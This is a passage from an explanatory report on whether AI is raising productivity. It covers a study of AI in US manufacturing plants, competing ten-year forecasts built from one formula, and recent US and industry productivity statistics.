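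*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in US manufacturing. The study linked Census Bureau surveys of businesses' AI use in 2017 and 2021 to production records. The businesses used older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict machine failures or recognise defects in pictures. About 23% of plants used any AI by 2021, before today's language models spread.

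Plants that used AI more had lower total factor productivity at first. After McElheran and colleagues adjusted for many other differences between plants, a difference of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. To separate the effect of AI from other reasons for low productivity, they also used differences in whether a shortage of AI skills had held plants back from adopting it, and estimated a loss of about 44%. They stress that this estimate applies to plants on the margin of adopting AI, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway. Both methods suggest a loss, but the estimates are so far apart that its size is very uncertain.

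The plants also showed signs of disruption. They held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff in the short term. Older plants were affected most. About half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well before, such as regularly reviewing production targets with staff. A new prediction system may have made those routines seem unnecessary.

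Later, between 2017 and 2021, younger plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had about 2% more growth in labour productivity. Early adopters of all ages also added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. But these results cover only businesses that survived. If AI projects helped put some of the weakest firms out of business, the survivors will look more successful than the average adopter was. McElheran and colleagues also didn't know the exact year each firm adopted AI, and their records end in 2022, so they couldn't tell how long the dip lasts.

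It is unclear whether language models follow the same curve. An office worker can start using a chatbot without stopping a production line, so the initial loss should usually be smaller. The executives' answers also suggest this, since most reported no effect and the rest reported more gains than losses. Agents that take over whole processes might cause a larger initial loss, because a firm has to decide who checks their work and what happens when they fail.

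Many firms also aren't reorganising, so a J-curve can't explain their disappointing results. In North Carolina, where AI use closely matches the national pattern, most businesses with AI had made no operational changes to support it. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found that investment in reorganising work is growing more slowly than during the computer boom of the 1990s, even after allowing for spending that official statistics may miss. An Atlanta Fed survey suggests that US firms will make about $280 billion of such intangible AI investments in 2026. Firms that have only bought subscriptions may still have the costs of reorganising, and any larger gains, ahead of them.

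## National productivity: forecasts and figures

National statistics cover every kind of firm, whether it has reorganised around AI, only pays for subscriptions or doesn't use AI at all. If gains from AI are spreading well beyond software, these statistics should eventually show it. Economists have also tried to forecast how large the national gain could be.

### One formula, two answers

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that both forecasts came from the same formula.

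The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. When a task gets cheaper, the whole economy gains by roughly the saving on that task multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.2%. For AI, the formula has four parts:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of costs

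A task is exposed if AI could do it or speed it up. The calculation includes labour's share because AI saves workers' time, but a task may also need machines and buildings.

Acemoglu's inputs give 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66%, or about 0.07% a year. Aghion and Bunel's give 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8%, or about 0.7% a year. The table starts with Acemoglu's forecast and replaces one input at a time.

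| Input replaced | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's tasks that AI actually changes, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. This difference accounts for most of the tenfold gap between the forecasts. Their estimates of how much AI saves where firms use it are much closer, so the forecasts differ mainly in how many kinds of work the gains will reach.

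Acemoglu's inputs now look low because they date from a time when AI mostly answered questions and drafted text, and agents can now complete many freelance projects. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected productivity gains of almost 0.5% a year, much closer to Aghion and Bunel's forecast than to Acemoglu's, though most had seen no effect yet.

A newer paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030, and the MIT Stone Center converts the results to annual rates. In the modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, people use it for 20% of the work on those tasks, and it makes that work 35% more productive. Total factor productivity then rises by 0.12 percentage points a year. In the extreme scenario, the same three inputs are 50%, 60% and 123%, and the gain is 2.1 points a year. Because the result depends so heavily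 on the inputs, the formula is more useful for showing what a forecast depends on than for choosing between forecasts.

### If only software and customer support gained

The same formula can estimate the national gain if AI helped only with software and customer support, given each activity's share of the economy. The information sector employs 1.8% of US workers, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), which uses official statistics. But that sector includes broadcasting and telecommunications, and many programmers work elsewhere. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite research that finds programming-heavy jobs are concentrated in professional and technical services. Computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 7.6% of employment in the study Imas cites, are a better upper limit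 for software's share. The 2% share used here for customer support is an assumption.

The cost savings can come from the measured gains in final output. GitHub developers published about 30% more releases with all the coding tools combined. If their hours stayed the same, each release took 23% less labour (1 − 1/1.3). Support agents at the software company resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took 13% less labour. With labour's share at 57%, the results are:

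| Work | Share of employment | Labour saved | National gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, information sector only | 1.8% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Software, all computer and mathematical occupations | 7.6% | 23% | 1.0% |
| Customer support | 2% (assumed) | 13% | 0.15% |

Even with the broader definition of software, the total gain is a little over 1%, and it happens only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to national growth, which would be hard to notice.

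Some of these assumptions could be too low. Computer specialists earn more than most workers, so their share of the economy is larger than their share of the workforce. If they earned twice the average of everyone else, the software gain would be a little under 2%. But Chen and Stratton's data on firms rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, which would limit the software gain to about 0.5%.

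Lower software prices would not add to this gain, because the formula already includes the saving, whether or not the software company passes it on to customers. A much larger national gain would require AI to speed up work in other occupations, or cheap software to let firms do something they weren't doing before.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so it leaves out the value of new products. Suppose AI helps a company develop a drug for a disease that had no treatment. The formula would count the hours saved in the laboratory but not the benefit to patients, which could be far larger.

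Acemoglu's forecast also leaves out faster research, whose effects build up over time. If AI raised annual growth in total factor productivity from 1% to 1.2%, productivity after ten years would be about 2% higher than otherwise, three times the gain Acemoglu forecasts. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve say AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their examples are protein science, AI research itself and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the motion of fluids.

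Large changes in how firms organise work are also hard to describe as savings on separate tasks. The formula works well if an insurer uses AI to draft the same letters in less time. But the insurer might instead settle simple claims within minutes of an accident, so that customers never have to write and there are no letters to draft. Applying the formula would then require an estimate of what the new service was worth, which a list of the old tasks doesn't provide.

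Given these omissions, large gains are possible but not necessarily likely. In Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that AI is creating "the potential to have massive productivity gains". Acemoglu responds to such hopes by pointing to the kinds of tasks that AI can do now. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, adds that the evidence on savings comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Firms may save less when they use AI for complex work that depends on local knowledge.

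Bottlenecks could make even the low forecast too high. The formula treats every hour saved as available for other production. But a programmer may use a saved hour to write code that then waits for review, and a doctor may save too few minutes to fit in another appointment. If only half of the saving in Acemoglu's forecast led to more output, the ten-year gain would be 0.33%.

Bottlenecks matter more as AI improves. Even if AI did a fifth of all the work in the economy at no cost, output could rise by at most 25% while the rest took as much labour as before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports that Jones expects such bottlenecks to hold back growth even when AI automates research. It also describes a model in which growth accelerates without limit despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

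A forecast can be too high if it treats a productivity gain as a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects an average productivity gain of 175.1% on the affected tasks. It multiplies that by the 19.9% of tasks that AI can automate and by labour's 57% share, which gives a national gain of about 20% in ten years. But someone who works 175.1% faster saves only 64% of the time, and using 64% instead reduces the national gain to about 7%. The higher figure would be right only if people spent much more on whatever had become cheaper. The calculation also omits the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, which Acemoglu puts at 23%. Including it would lower the 7% to 1.7%.

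### The latest US figures

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, business productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

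The yearly figure is the better guide. An annual rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace continued for a year, so 3.6% means output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. If statisticians had counted 0.25% too few hours in that quarter, the annual rate would be one percentage point too high.

Mistakes of that size are common. In *Productivity and Costs* (September 2026), the Bureau put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, but by November it had raised the figure to 2.1%. It first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9% in *Productivity and Costs* (January 2026), then raised that to 5.2% after revising hours down, with its estimate of output unchanged. Growth fell to 1.8% in the next quarter, and AI's usefulness can't have changed enough in that time to explain the swing.

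Counting hours is especially hard when immigration is changing. *Q1 2026*, an analysis of the productivity revival, explains that the Bureau corrects its employment estimates with unemployment insurance records. Employers may leave unauthorised immigrants out of those records. Suppose a builder employs 100 people but reports only 97. The statistics then divide the output of 100 people by 97, which overstates output per worker by about 3%. This distorts measured productivity growth only if the share of missing workers changes, which may have happened in 2024 and 2025, according to the analysis.

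### Busy staff and weak hiring

Output per hour can also rise when firms use the same staff and equipment more intensively. A restaurant with four waiters might serve 50 meals on a quiet evening and 60 on a busy one. Its labour productivity is 20% higher on the busy evening, even though its methods are the same.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a productivity measure that tries to remove the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Frey reports that it grew by only 0.2% over the year to the last quarter of 2025, and contrasts this with the headline rate of 1.8%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.8% is an annualized rate for one quarter while the 0.2% covers a full year. Even so, 0.2% is very low, which suggests that much of the growth in 2025 came from this extra effort. Statisticians can't observe such effort directly, so the adjusted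 figure is uncertain.

Weak hiring can also raise output per hour. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), the economist Matthew Martin says that slow growth in the labour force has held down total hours while output has kept rising. AI could be one reason why firms hire less, but they may also be unsure about demand or find that few people are looking for work.

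A firm that can't find new staff may manage for a while by asking more of its existing staff, but productivity will fall back if it later hires. Weak hiring can also hold productivity down because fewer people move to jobs that suit them better, as the economist Nicole Cervi points out. Output per hour doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Heavy users of AI are not in the lead

Targeted News Service reports that, in the Bureau's release of 20 November 2026, total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025. Wholesale trade had the largest gain, ahead of information and finance, two of the heaviest users of AI. If AI were driving national productivity, productivity should grow fastest in the industries that use AI most.

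Wholesalers' labour productivity rose by 4.4% in 2025, as output grew by 3.1% and hours fell by 1.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Some wholesalers may well use AI to predict orders or manage stock, but part of the rise in their total factor productivity could be a recovery from a 1.2% fall the year before.

The industries that led productivity growth in the previous year, 2024, don't fit the AI explanation either. Total factor productivity rose in 13 of 21 industries that year, led by retail and agriculture, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). The bureau's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* shows that it rose 6.0% in retail and 0.8% in information, and fell 0.3% in manufacturing. Even in early May 2026, only about 14% of retail businesses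 were using AI.

Total factor productivity across private business rose by 0.8% in 2025, when output grew by 2.6% and combined labour and capital by 1.7%. Productivity growth had slowed in each of the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), while AI use spread. Other changes could have hidden a small benefit from AI, but a large one should have been easier to see.

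Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compared labour productivity across industries, grouped by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance, and professional and business services were in the high group, while construction, utilities, transport and hospitality were in the low group. Productivity has grown faster in the high group, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady over time. The high group was already growing faster before generative AI, so that lead can't be a result of it.

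Industry figures could miss some of AI's effect. If a retailer rents an AI service that helps it sell more, the gain may be split among the retailer, the AI company and the owner of the data centre. Statisticians also often infer the output of services from revenue. A law firm that uses AI to draft twice as many contracts at half the price earns the same revenue as before, so its output will seem unchanged unless the price index reflects the lower price.

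In the Netherlands, labour productivity in the commercial sector rose by 2.5% in 2025, mainly because of trade and industry, according to ActuMa's *Arbeidsproductiviteit stijgt, maar groei komt met minder gewerkte uren* (2026). Hours fell, as in US wholesaling. The two countries define their sectors differently, and one year is a short period, but the Dutch growth rate shows that the US did not need an exceptional AI boom to reach 2%. Trade was also a main contributor in the Netherlands, though it isn't where office agents and coding assistants have spread fastest.

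### Did the pickup begin before generative AI?

US productivity has grown faster in recent years than in the 2010s. *Q1 2026* puts the trend at 2.5% a year, compared with less than 2.0% between 2009 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues accept that growth has picked up but think the change mostly predates today's AI. They also note that most firms use AI very little or not at all, so it has had little chance to affect national productivity.

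The Bureau estimates that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year in the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Productivity rose 2.1% over the latest year, so growth has not sped up relative to that average. This doesn't prove that AI has had no effect, because growth might have slowed without it.

The same Federal Reserve staff nevertheless expect AI to have large and lasting effects. They consider it a *general purpose technology*, an invention that, like electricity, raises productivity for many years because it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions. Firms may need years to learn how to use such a technology, and their output may even fall at first, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. Carollo and colleagues base their judgement about AI's lasting effects on earlier technologies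 and AI's rapid progress, and they did not estimate the size or timing of the later gains.

The information sector provides the best evidence that gains have already begun. Its output per worker rose by 13.70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17% for the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog. The sector's growth has long been faster than the economy's, but it has averaged only 7.68% a year since 2010. Growth sped up while coding agents were spreading, and more than a third of the sector's businesses use AI.

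Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, the national effect would be limited. If the sector produces 5% of GDP, the extra 6 percentage points of growth would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth. That would be three times the annual effect in the software and support example, and large for a sector with 1.8% of the country's workers.

But the sector also includes data centres, which produce a lot with few staff because they are full of expensive equipment. When a company opens one, output per worker rises even if no programmer works any faster. In 2024, the sector's output grew by 4.1% while its labour input fell by 0.9%, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.8% because capital grew by 6.5%. If the latest jump has the same cause, it reflects investment in AI more than the benefits of using it.

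Levanon, in *A Productivity Regime Shift in the White-Collar Core*, finds a broader pattern, with output rising faster than employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These industries employ many of the people whose work AI is most likely to affect, so the pattern is consistent with AI's productivity gains starting to spread beyond software. Levanon acknowledges that the comparison is rough because it counts employees instead of hours and combines two sets of statistics that define industries differently. Soto and colleagues, who account for hours, find no clear break from earlier trends in much the same industries. They suggest watching whether the productivity gap between these industries and those least exposed to AI widens, which would be a better sign of AI's influence than another strong quarter for the whole economy.
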